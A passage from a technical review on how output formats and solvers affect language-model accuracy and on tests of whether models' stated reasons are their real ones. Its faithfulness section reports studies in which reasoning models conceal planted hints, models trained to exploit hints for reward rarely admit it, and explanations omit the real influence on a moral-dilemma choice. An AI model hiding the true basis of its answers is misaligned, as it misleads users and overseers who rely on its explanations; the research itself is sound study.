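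The paper's own sample output concerns a boy of 10 who snores, stops breathing in his sleep and is drowsy in class, and a trial on sleep apnoea. LLMMatch rejected him because the trial's text didn't specifically include children. VERDICT accepted him, which matched the label. It also counted him as meeting the requirement for a stable medical history with no change in medicines that affect sleepiness, which a reviewer could check against his record. Three of the text-only matchers, including LLMMatch, flagged that the record had no information about changes in his medicines. Further down, VERDICT's explanation lists changes in medication among the things to confirm at the visit.

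## Benchmark experiments: what structure does to accuracy

VERDICT lost no accuracy by having a language model translate cases into logic, but its developers tested it on one task with a few hundred patients. Other researchers have run broader experiments on how structure affects accuracy, where "structure" can mean either a fixed output format, in which the language model still makes the decision, or a solver pipeline, in which it only translates the case. One kind of structure may reduce accuracy even if the other does not.

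### How a mask can change an answer

Software usually enforces a format by constrained decoding. At each step, it sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1 again. In a slightly shortened version of the formula that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use in *Constrained Decoding*, the new probability of a token $s_t$ is

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s' \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s' \mid x, s_{<t})$$

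Here $x$ is the prompt, $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of tokens that the format permits next. $Z_t$ is the total probability of these tokens before masking.

Suppose the bank's form accepts only "approve" or "refuse", and that for the applicant with a ratio of 2.5 the model divides its probability among three tokens:

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
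| "Unfortunately" | 0.60 | 0 |
| "approve" | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
| "refuse" | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |

Without the mask, the model would refuse the applicant about three times in four, because a letter that begins with "Unfortunately" nearly always ends in a refusal. With the mask, it approves her more than half the time. The mask works one token at a time, so it removes "Unfortunately" without accounting for how the letter would probably have ended.

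The numbers are invented and rather extreme. If the prompt had included an instruction to answer with one of two words, the model would have given "Unfortunately" very little probability, and the mask would have changed almost nothing. The effect of a mask therefore depends on how much probability the model, given the prompt, already assigns to the outputs the mask allows. This is one reason the studies below have conflicting results.

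### An answer with no room for working

The recent debate began with Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five language models, which newer ones have long since replaced, mainly on answers in JSON, a notation for labelled fields that other software can read. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON in any layout, and 49.3% when the prompt prescribed the fields. Unreadable output can't explain the drop, since only 0.13% of the model's JSON answers failed to parse. (Claude 3 Haiku fell much further, from 87.0% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON answers on this task failed to parse.)

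In another task, the model had to join the last letters of several words. When Tam and his co-authors switched on the provider's JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reason field in every response, so it answered without working anything out first. It did much worse than when a prompt merely asked for JSON.

On classification tasks, by contrast, structured output often improved accuracy. In JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash was considerably better at choosing among 49 diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suspect that JSON mode helped by restricting the answers the model could give.

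Skipping the working can reduce accuracy for a mathematical reason. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token, which limits how much it can compute per token. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model gets one such pass, however large the problem is. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether any route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way connections. As the network grows, the routes can get longer, but the number of layers stays the same.

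They prove that under any format with finitely many possible outputs, such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can handle. The route problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, and most complexity theorists believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no model can solve the route problem for networks of every size by answering at once. A second proof shows that the limit disappears if the format has the form

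$$G_a \to R\,G$$

where $R$ is a stretch of working and $G$ is the original answer format. For any step-by-step procedure that finishes in a reasonable time, there is then some model that can carry it out in $R$ and report the result in $G$.

The first proof helps explain some very poor scores. In one test in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text. It solved 10% when the interface forced it to submit its answer through a tool call, which in practice it did without writing any reasoning first. The proof doesn't apply to a form with a free-text field for reasons, because such a form has infinitely many possible outputs. It also doesn't rule out getting small cases right in one pass, such as comparing 2.5 with 3.

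The experiments by Banerjee and colleagues also suggest that leaving out the written reasoning hurts accuracy more than the mask does. They gave nine open models word problems whose answer is a formula. When the models answered immediately, adding a mask changed their accuracy by between −1 and +5 percentage points. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, with no mask, eight of the nine improved by up to 9 points and the other's score did not change.

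The paper's own method, also called CRANE, combines the two. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, the software applies the mask until the closing marker, and then the model writes freely again. This gave the best score for all nine models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, scored 38%, compared with 29% under either a constant mask or free reasoning. Part of the gain came from better syntax, since 18% of the formulas this model wrote after free reasoning were malformed.

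### The request and the mask

An output format can leave room for reasoning and still reduce accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran the same prompts with and without a mask that enforces the format, to separate two possible causes of this loss. Asking for a format may by itself change what a model writes, and enforcing it with the mask may change it further.

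The experiment tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with responses in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each format had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The models ran with the hidden scratchpad, which some can use to reason before replying, switched off.

Six of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. For these, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average and the mask lowered it by another 1.6, so the request accounted for about 70% of the loss. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, as intended, but this didn't recover any of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% without the mask and 55.7% with it.

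Merely asking for a format made models worse at mathematics, and Lee and his co-authors suggest that this is because it disrupts their working. Of the formatted answers, 71% were shorter than the same model's free answer to the same question. Models were most likely to go from right to wrong on questions where the format had shortened or lengthened their output the most. This is a correlation, and harder questions might produce both effects. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the model first answered freely and then, in a second call, put its answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

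Writing quality also fell when the open model Qwen3-8B had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another language model scored its texts 13.7 points lower, and still 10.1 points lower with the LaTeX commands removed, so most of the drop was in the prose itself.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, instead did slightly better with a format than without one when no mask was used, by 1.2 to 2.5 points on average. The gains were largest on logic puzzles, where the form seems to have made two of the models work more systematically. When a mask enforced the format, GPT-5.4-nano coped well with JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think its developers had trained it on structured output mainly in JSON.

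*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. On 200 school mathematics problems, asking three open models for JSON lowered their accuracy little or not at all, while the mask lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and their results for the mask are close. In the experiments by Lee and his co-authors, the mask lowered the model's accuracy by about 2 points. The results for the request differ more, and in Lee's experiments it lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The difference in tasks may explain this. If a request lowers accuracy by cutting the working short, it should do less harm on school problems that need only a few lines. The result for Llama is harder to reconcile with a general rule that masks have little effect on accuracy. A developer who wants to know the effect on a particular model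 has to measure it.

### Claude Haiku 4.5, with a loss and without

*The Format Tax* found that format requirements did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, but two months later Fan reported a large drop. On 100 competition problems of the highest difficulty level, Haiku scored 88.7% in free text and 52.5% in JSON, a loss of 36.2 points. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.6 points, scoring 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON.

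Fan thinks Lee and his co-authors missed such losses because their tasks were too easy for the newer models. The difference in difficulty seems too small to matter much for Haiku, which scored 91.8% in free text on Lee's mathematics problems and 88.7% on Fan's.

The forms differed far more. Fan's instructions were 1,774 characters long. They told the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, name potential pitfalls, check each step, and describe another way to verify the result. Fan also tried shorter forms on the same problems, in separate runs with slightly different baselines:

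| Model | Free text | Reasoning and answer only | Short list of steps | Full form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The two studies agree on comparable forms. Haiku again lost no accuracy when the form had only a reasoning field and an answer field, similar to the form in the earlier study.

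The full form also made Haiku run out of tokens. Fan had limited each response to 2,048, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit that limit. Of those 49 responses, 45 were wrong. With the earlier study's limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%, and its loss shrank by about 87%, from 36.2 points to 4.7.

Fan's suggested remedy is to let the model reason first and fill in the form afterwards. In that experiment, Haiku scored 89.0% in free text, 54.3% when it reasoned and formatted at the same time, and 82.0% when it did the formatting second. The share of the loss that it recovered was

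$$\frac{82.0 - 54.3}{89.0 - 54.3} = \frac{27.7}{34.7} \approx 80\%$$

However, the reasoning-first prompt also used a much smaller form, with three main fields instead of seven. That form resembles the short list of steps in the table, with which Haiku scored 86.0% while reasoning and formatting at once. The smaller form could therefore account for the whole recovery. The two-call test by Lee and his co-authors is better evidence that order matters, because they kept the required format the same.

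Fan's broader explanation is that a format uses up a model's spare capacity. A model with enough to spare can handle the extra work, while a model near its limit gets worse at the task. Haiku and Sonnet don't fit this easily, because Fan defines capability as accuracy in free text on these same problems, and by that measure the two are practically equal. Fan attributes Haiku's collapse to its needing many more words. On the 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. A simpler explanation is that Haiku already writes at length, the format made it write even more, and the software cut off its output.

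GPT-4o-mini is a better example of the effect Fan describes. None of its responses hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%, still far below its 62.3% in free text. Fan also gave it a long prompt that requested the same content in plain prose. This lowered its score by 8.6 points, so the format itself accounts for about 19 points of the drop.

Even Sonnet may lose accuracy when it has to fill in the full form. When Fan later repeated that test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, not to the format, and kept the original figure. But Sonnet's scores in free text and on the two middle-sized forms remained stable. Whatever changed lowered its accuracy only on the full form, so the format contributed to the drop.

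Fan found that the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. This seven-problem difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

### Valid forms with wrong contents

Small models that can run on a phone or laptop show another kind of failure. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, which used three of these models, a mask that allowed only a short answer field raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid in format but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and software that checked only the format would have missed these errors.

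Ray also had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt simply asked for JSON, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. With a mask, every entry was again valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, one request was for 30 minutes with Leo, and the entry had the right person, date, time and topic but booked 180 minutes. A format check would not catch this error, because 180 is a valid number of minutes.

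Nguyen and colleagues argue that masks get blamed for losses they don't cause. They prove that if the prompt, the required format and the preceding reasoning stay the same, and the format permits the correct answer $Y^*$, a mask can't make that answer less likely. Its new probability is

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by their product either leaves the probability the same or raises it.

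This result is consistent with the loan example, where the mask made a refusal less likely, because the two count correct answers differently. In the proof, an answer is wrong if software can't extract it in the required format, so a letter beginning "Unfortunately" counts as wrong even if it goes on to refuse the loan. Under that rule, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer, "refuse", from 0.15 to 0.375. The rule is right for a bank whose software reads only the decision field. If a person would have read the letter, however, the mask lowers the rate of correct refusals from about 75% to 37.5%.

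In tests on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, Nguyen and his co-authors generally found that masks helped or did no harm when the prompt matched the format. Rules about the content of the answer improved accuracy more reliably, by up to 17.4%. In the task of joining last letters, for example, one such rule allowed only four-letter answers when there were four names. A bank could do the same with a decision field that accepts only two words, but it has no such rule for what makes a good reason. Forcing models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step" had mixed results, and lowered one model's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6%.

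Ray's calendar result is puzzling if the proof is right, because all the entries were already valid without the mask, and a correctly built mask doesn't alter an output that already fits the format. Something else probably differed between the two conditions. The mask may have been stricter about spacing or field order than the program that checked validity, or the serving software may have behaved differently. Ray attributes the loss of accuracy to the whole system, not the model alone, and found that SmolLM2's accuracy under the same mask changed with the software that ran it. In the main experiment, the mask made SmolLM2 more accurate because so much of its unmasked JSON was unusable.

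### When a solver makes the decision

In a solver pipeline, a format only passes a problem to the program that solves it. Four systems from 2023 established the basic designs and differ in how much of the work they leave to the language model.

In Faithful CoT, the model breaks a question into smaller ones and writes code for each, which an ordinary interpreter or planning program then runs. For the loan, the model would have to write the division and then the comparison. In SatLM, the model writes down only the conditions, such as the income, the instalments and the three-times rule, and the solver works out how to combine them. Logic-LM chooses a logical language to suit the problem and, if the solver can't run the translation, sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. LINC translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, passes them to a theorem prover,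 and takes a majority vote over several runs.

All four remove errors in the deduction, but none guarantees a correct translation. An error message helps only if the faulty translation fails to run. A vote helps if the model makes different mistakes each time, but not if it misreads a sentence the same way every time.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often translations run and how often they are right. They gave three open models 203 logic problems written by experts, and used the theorem prover Prover9 to check the results. Converted from percentages into numbers of problems, their results are:

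| Model | Free reasoning: runs / correct | Mask throughout: runs / correct | CRANE: runs / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 110 / 38 | 156 / 57 | 154 / 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 144 / 75 | 178 / 76 | 178 / 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 / 65 | 175 / 80 | 174 / 94 |

Here the mask never reduced the number of correct translations. The grammar allowed the models to reason in comments, and a translation that doesn't run is useless to a solver. But most of the translations that ran only because of the mask were wrong. For Llama, 59 more translations ran but only 15 more were correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, 34 more ran and one more was correct. In many of these cases, the prover returned a properly derived answer to the wrong problem, when without the mask someone would have seen an error message. Even the best result in the table, Llama with CRANE, includes 80 translations that ran but were wrong.

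These are small models by current standards, and stronger ones translate much better. But the chance of an error grows with the number of conditions in a case. If a model translates each condition correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the conditions in a ten-condition case right only about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Some of the faulty conditions won't affect the decision, so the decisions will be right more often than that, but the explanation will still list the faulty conditions.

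Whether a solver raises accuracy depends on whether the model is better at translating a problem than at solving it. Models have improved greatly at both since 2023, so the early advantage of solvers over chains of thought may no longer hold. Logic puzzles are a good test because a solver given the right conditions will always find the answer. In experiments by Lee and his co-authors, Qwen3-32B solved 64.8% of such puzzles in free text without its hidden scratchpad and 77.0% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 83.8% without a scratchpad. A pipeline pairing Qwen3-32B with a solver, which they didn't test, would have to translate roughly four in five puzzles correctly to beat the model working alone with its scratchpad.

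VERDICT's results don't settle this either, because its developers ran the reasoning models at minimal effort. A fairer test would run a current reasoning model on the same cases without a time limit, and also count the translations that ran but were wrong.

### Right answers with the wrong reasons

All these scores measure only whether the final answer matches an answer key. So if using a form with a reasoning field doesn't reduce accuracy, a bank still doesn't know whether the field contains the reasons for the decision.

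A solver's derivation produces the answer, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the translation was correct. Suppose the model reads the applicant's instalments as 120,000 a year instead of 12,000. The ratio becomes 0.25 and the solver refuses the loan, which is the right decision. A benchmark would count this as a success, but the explanation would wrongly tell the applicant she needs an income of 360,000.

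Fixed formats can also hide how a decision came about. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its answer before its reason, the reason was a post-hoc explanation, and anyone reading the raw output could see that. But the order of fields in JSON carries no meaning, so software can store them in any order. An auditor who opened the file later couldn't tell from it whether the decision or the reason came first.

The most dependable way to avoid losing accuracy to a required format is to let the model answer freely and then fill in the form in a second call. This creates a similar difficulty, because the reasons in the form are a summary written after the decision, and the summary may leave out a doubt or tidy up a step. A bank that works this way needs to keep the free-form answer as well as the form, because only the free-form answer existed when the model reached its decision.

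## Tests of whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a free-form answer written at the moment of decision may give reasons that played no part in it. Researchers can't tell this from the text alone, so they change what the model is given and see how it answers. VERDICT's developers, for example, removed the stated reasons from patients' records. Other researchers add something to the question to influence the answer, corrupt the written reasoning, or use an explanation to predict how the model will answer in other cases.

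### Planting a hint

Someone checking a model's explanation does not know the true reason for the answer, so cannot compare the two. Turpin and colleagues (2023) got around this by adding a cue to the prompt that could influence the answer. In one experiment, the right option in every worked example was A. In another, the user's message suggested an answer. When a cue pulled the model towards a wrong option, the researchers knew at least one cause of the answer and could look for it in the chain of thought, but they almost never found it there. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, repeated both experiments and found no mention of either cue in the samples they read.

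Those models wrote out their reasoning because a prompt asked them to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, which do so unprompted. They used six kinds of hint and roughly this procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
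4. Count how many of the remaining chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not a sign of reliability. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

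Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. His hints always pointed to a wrong option. Five of the six kinds added text to the question, and these switched the answer in 10,276 runs. (The sixth moved the wrong option to position A, which leaves no wording for a chain to refer to.) Young then had two automatic methods judge whether each chain acknowledged the hint:

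| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
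| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude as judge, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, probably because the tests differed, so they aren't evidence that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young points out that his hints were blunter. He gave the professor credentials, described the grader in plain English where Chen's group had used a snippet of code, and told the model outright to use the stolen answer. Models are probably more likely to mention a hint that is harder to overlook.

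The two methods of judging also use different criteria for what counts as acknowledging a hint. The keyword search accepts any chain containing a phrase such as "the professor believes", and only the rest go to the panel. Claude had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. Suppose a chain contains the professor's opinion, then a claim to solve the problem independently, then an argument for the professor's option. The keyword search would accept it, but Claude probably wouldn't. The mention might be enough for an auditor looking for warning signs, but the chain would mislead someone who wants the reason for the answer. Young had no human-labelled sample to show which method was more accurate.

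Most users never see the chain, so they will usually not learn about the hint. A separate keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked for one option, and short answers leave most things out.

The test covers only the cause that the experimenter planted, so it can't establish that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. A chain that mentions the professor may still omit something else in the question that influenced the answer more.

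### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, tested the chain itself by cutting it off partway and asking for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after one step as after ten, it didn't need the other nine. They also inserted mistakes into the chain. In the loan example, an experimenter could change the ratio in the chain from 2.5 to 3.5 and let the model continue. If the model bases its decision on the chain, it should now approve the loan.

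Lanham's group found that answers often stayed the same after either kind of damage, though how often varied a good deal by task. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own questions, a planted mistake changed the final answer only 9.6% of the time.

The answer may stay the same because the mistake didn't matter, or because the model corrected it in a later step. The network may also have compared 2.5 with 3 internally, in which case the chain describes the decision correctly but didn't cause it. So a low score shows that the model doesn't depend on the text, but it doesn't show that the text is false.

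A high score has the opposite weakness. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a biased argument for option B that never mentions the professor, and the model then relies on this argument. The chain would pass Lanham's test, because damaging the argument would change the answer, but it would fail Turpin's, because it omits the hint's influence. A model can do well on either test alone because Lanham's measures whether the text influences the answer, while Turpin's measures whether the text leaves out an influence.

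The choice of measure can change the result. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two published measures of faithfulness to rank models' explanations of their own answers and pick the best ones as examples for prompts. They found that such measures can disagree substantially, and that this affected which explanations they picked.

### Predicting the next answer

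The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from a test that requires no tricks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that if an explanation states how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar cases. They also think hint tests will stop working because better models won't fall for the hints. (That hasn't happened yet in Young's study, where hints still pulled between 20% and 45% of each model's answers to the wrong option.)

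In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, receives the description, the decision, and a new patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. It predicts what the first model will decide about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The new patients come from the same medical dataset as the first, which keeps the combinations of features realistic.

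The score, which Mayne and colleagues call normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 divided by 0.30, or 33%. An explanation that made the predictor less accurate would score below zero.

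The experiment covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with 7,000 pairs of cases on health, income, marketing, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy when the results were averaged over five predictors. The scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 more correct predictions per hundred. The result held when the researchers changed the predictors and the prompts, and when they gave the predictors the chain of thought instead of the explanation.

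No explanation can make an inconsistent model fully predictable, so Mayne's group estimated the highest score that two of the models could have reached. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B scored 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

An explanation might also help simply because it is sensible. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack, their own explanations should help more. They helped slightly more in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, and for Gemma 3 it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, the replacements produced between 88% and 95% of the gain.

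Most of the gain is available from a model that knows only the question and the answer. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the rest, which they attribute to self-knowledge. That remaining gain is real and counts against Sarkar's claim that a model has no access to how it reached its answer. Perhaps the models decide by similar criteria, so one can explain another's answers. That would help anyone who needs forecasts, but it also means that a good score is only weak evidence that an explanation came from the process it describes.

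### How a helpful explanation can omit a cause

Suppose the bank's language model refuses anyone whose income is too low for the instalments and everyone from one neighbourhood, but its explanations mention only income. Given 100 similar applications, an observer predicts 70 decisions correctly without the explanations and 90 with them. Errors fall from 30 to 10, which gives a score of 67%, far above that of any model in the study. The ten remaining errors could all involve applicants from that neighbourhood with adequate incomes.

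Every explanation of a refusal for low income would be true but incomplete, and the observer would be right to find them useful. Only the refused applicants from the neighbourhood would have received a false reason. The test could reveal the omission if some of the comparison cases differed in neighbourhood and someone checked which predictions failed instead of looking only at the score.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The stated principle can't account for both answers. The victims' sex evidently affected the choice, but the explanation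 didn't mention it.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors read it and then predict the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the larger ones. The causes were mostly less sinister than in the dilemma. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing someone's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing race, sex or age did not. The researchers conclude that the models mainly had trouble putting into words how they used relevant facts.

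The average also hides large differences between topics. Explanations scored 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where people may have the most reason to ask for them. Mayne's group concedes that an average of this kind may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The same goes for an individual borrower, who has to act on a single explanation.

### Answering the parts separately

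If free-form reasoning can conceal an influence, one remedy is to keep that influence away from most of the reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried this by splitting questions into smaller ones. In one example, the model has to answer whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. It first writes two smaller questions, one about when each band formed. New runs of the model, each given only one of these questions, answer 1996 and 2004. A final run receives the original question with these answers and chooses an option.

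For the loan, one fresh run would divide 30,000 by 12,000 without receiving the applicant's address, so the address couldn't affect the ratio. The final run would still receive the whole application, and its output might not reflect the ratio, but this would be more likely to show up as a contradiction.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate version in which the model wrote the same kind of questions and answers in a single run. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

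| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no written reasoning | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Smaller questions in one run | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Smaller questions in separate runs | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering the smaller questions in separate runs made the final answer depend more on the written steps and less on a suggestion from the user that the steps didn't mention. Accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with a chain of thought, which removed two thirds of the gain from using written reasoning. Some of the loss probably came from smaller questions that made no sense by themselves, a fault the researchers noticed when they read the output.

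The intermediate version is the most useful guide for designing a form. With its question-and-answer layout, the model relied on the text three times as often as with an ordinary chain, yet the user's wrong suggestion did more damage than under any other method. The layout tied the answer to the steps, but the suggestion could still influence the steps. Only separate runs reduced that influence. A solver pipeline has a similar advantage after formalisation because the solver receives only the written conditions. An address left out of them can't affect the solver, though it can still influence the model that writes them.

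How far this applies to current models is uncertain. The experiment used one model from 2023, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't know whether training a model to split questions would reduce the loss of accuracy. They also ranked the intermediate version above the ordinary chain by giving each measure equal weight, and anyone who cares mainly about hidden influence would reverse that order.

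### Checking an agent against its log

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent leaves an execution trace that can be used to check its claims, such as whether it searched a database. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that explanations for agents should be built on this record. An agent's written reasoning is a self-report that can differ from what it did, so they want each stated intention linked to the action and result that followed.

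The researchers compared this approach with SHAP and LIME, which explain a single output by ranking how much each input influenced it. Those methods worked reasonably well on a program that sorted job advertisements, where the ranking of influential words stayed fairly stable when the researchers altered the text. But an agent may fail at step 30 because it misread something at step 4, and a ranking of inputs doesn't locate that mistake.

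For the agents, GPT-5 read the logs and marked six kinds of fault, without knowing whether each run had succeeded. In 50 airline customer-service tasks, the agent lost track of the state of affairs in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. It succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it, a difference of 36 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of a 49% fall is relative. The success rates imply 31 successful runs, but the paper elsewhere gives 28. Nobody reports checking GPT-5's labels by hand.

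A fault in the log may not have caused the failure. On the airline tasks, faulty tool calls were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, perhaps because they were minor errors that the agent recovered from. To find out whether a particular fault mattered, someone would have to correct it and run the task again.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the log into an explanation for ordinary users. The system first divides the task into requirements, which for the question about the two bands would be one for each date. At every step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled and what evidence it has, with a pointer to the place in the log. Ordinary code then rejects any claim without a valid pointer and compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent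 looked up The Shins and then answered without checking Paramore, the requirement for Paramore's date would be labelled "ungrounded". Finally, a language model describes the checked report in prose and may not add anything to it.

The researchers ran this pipeline on 548 logs from three kinds of agent answering research questions. They also gave the same language model the same schema and had it fill in the whole report at once. For 32 of the logs, a person filled in the schema by hand as a reference. The score is the share of the reference entries that a report reproduced:

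| Agent | Logs annotated | Checked pipeline | Model filling in the schema alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool use | 12 | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act, which plans, acts and reflects | 12 | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL, from an earlier dataset | 8 | 0.644 | 0.046 |

The gap is very large, and the scoring rule explains part of it. An entry counts only if every item in it is right, including two kinds of evidence, the pointer, the change since the last step and the label. If an entry has six such items and a model gets each right 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole entry right only $0.65^6 \approx 0.075$ of the time. A model can therefore score that low even if its reports get most details right. The rule also favors the pipeline, because its code computes the changes and labels and never contradicts its own entries.

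Vineis and colleagues designed the schema, the pipeline and the score, so the experiment shows that their pipeline fills in their schema well, but not that the schema contains what users need. The 0.644 for TRAIL suggests that the score depends on the input. Those logs consist mainly of the agent's own reasoning and don't list separate tool calls, which leaves less to check. The figure is also imprecise because there are only eight of these logs.

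People's ratings of the finished prose were less extreme. Raters found every narrative from the checked pipeline at least partly faithful to the log. For narratives written from the model's unchecked reports, the share was 87%, which would be hard to explain if those reports were as bad as 0.06 suggests. However, raters considered only 48% of the narratives from unchecked reports sufficiently complete, compared with 94% from the checked pipeline. When the model summarised the raw log with no schema, raters rejected 46% of the results as unfaithful but found 73% complete enough. So the schema alone seems to have prevented many false statements, and the checks mostly prevented omissions. But the raters judged faithfulness against the annotations, which use the same schema and may favour prose organised around it.

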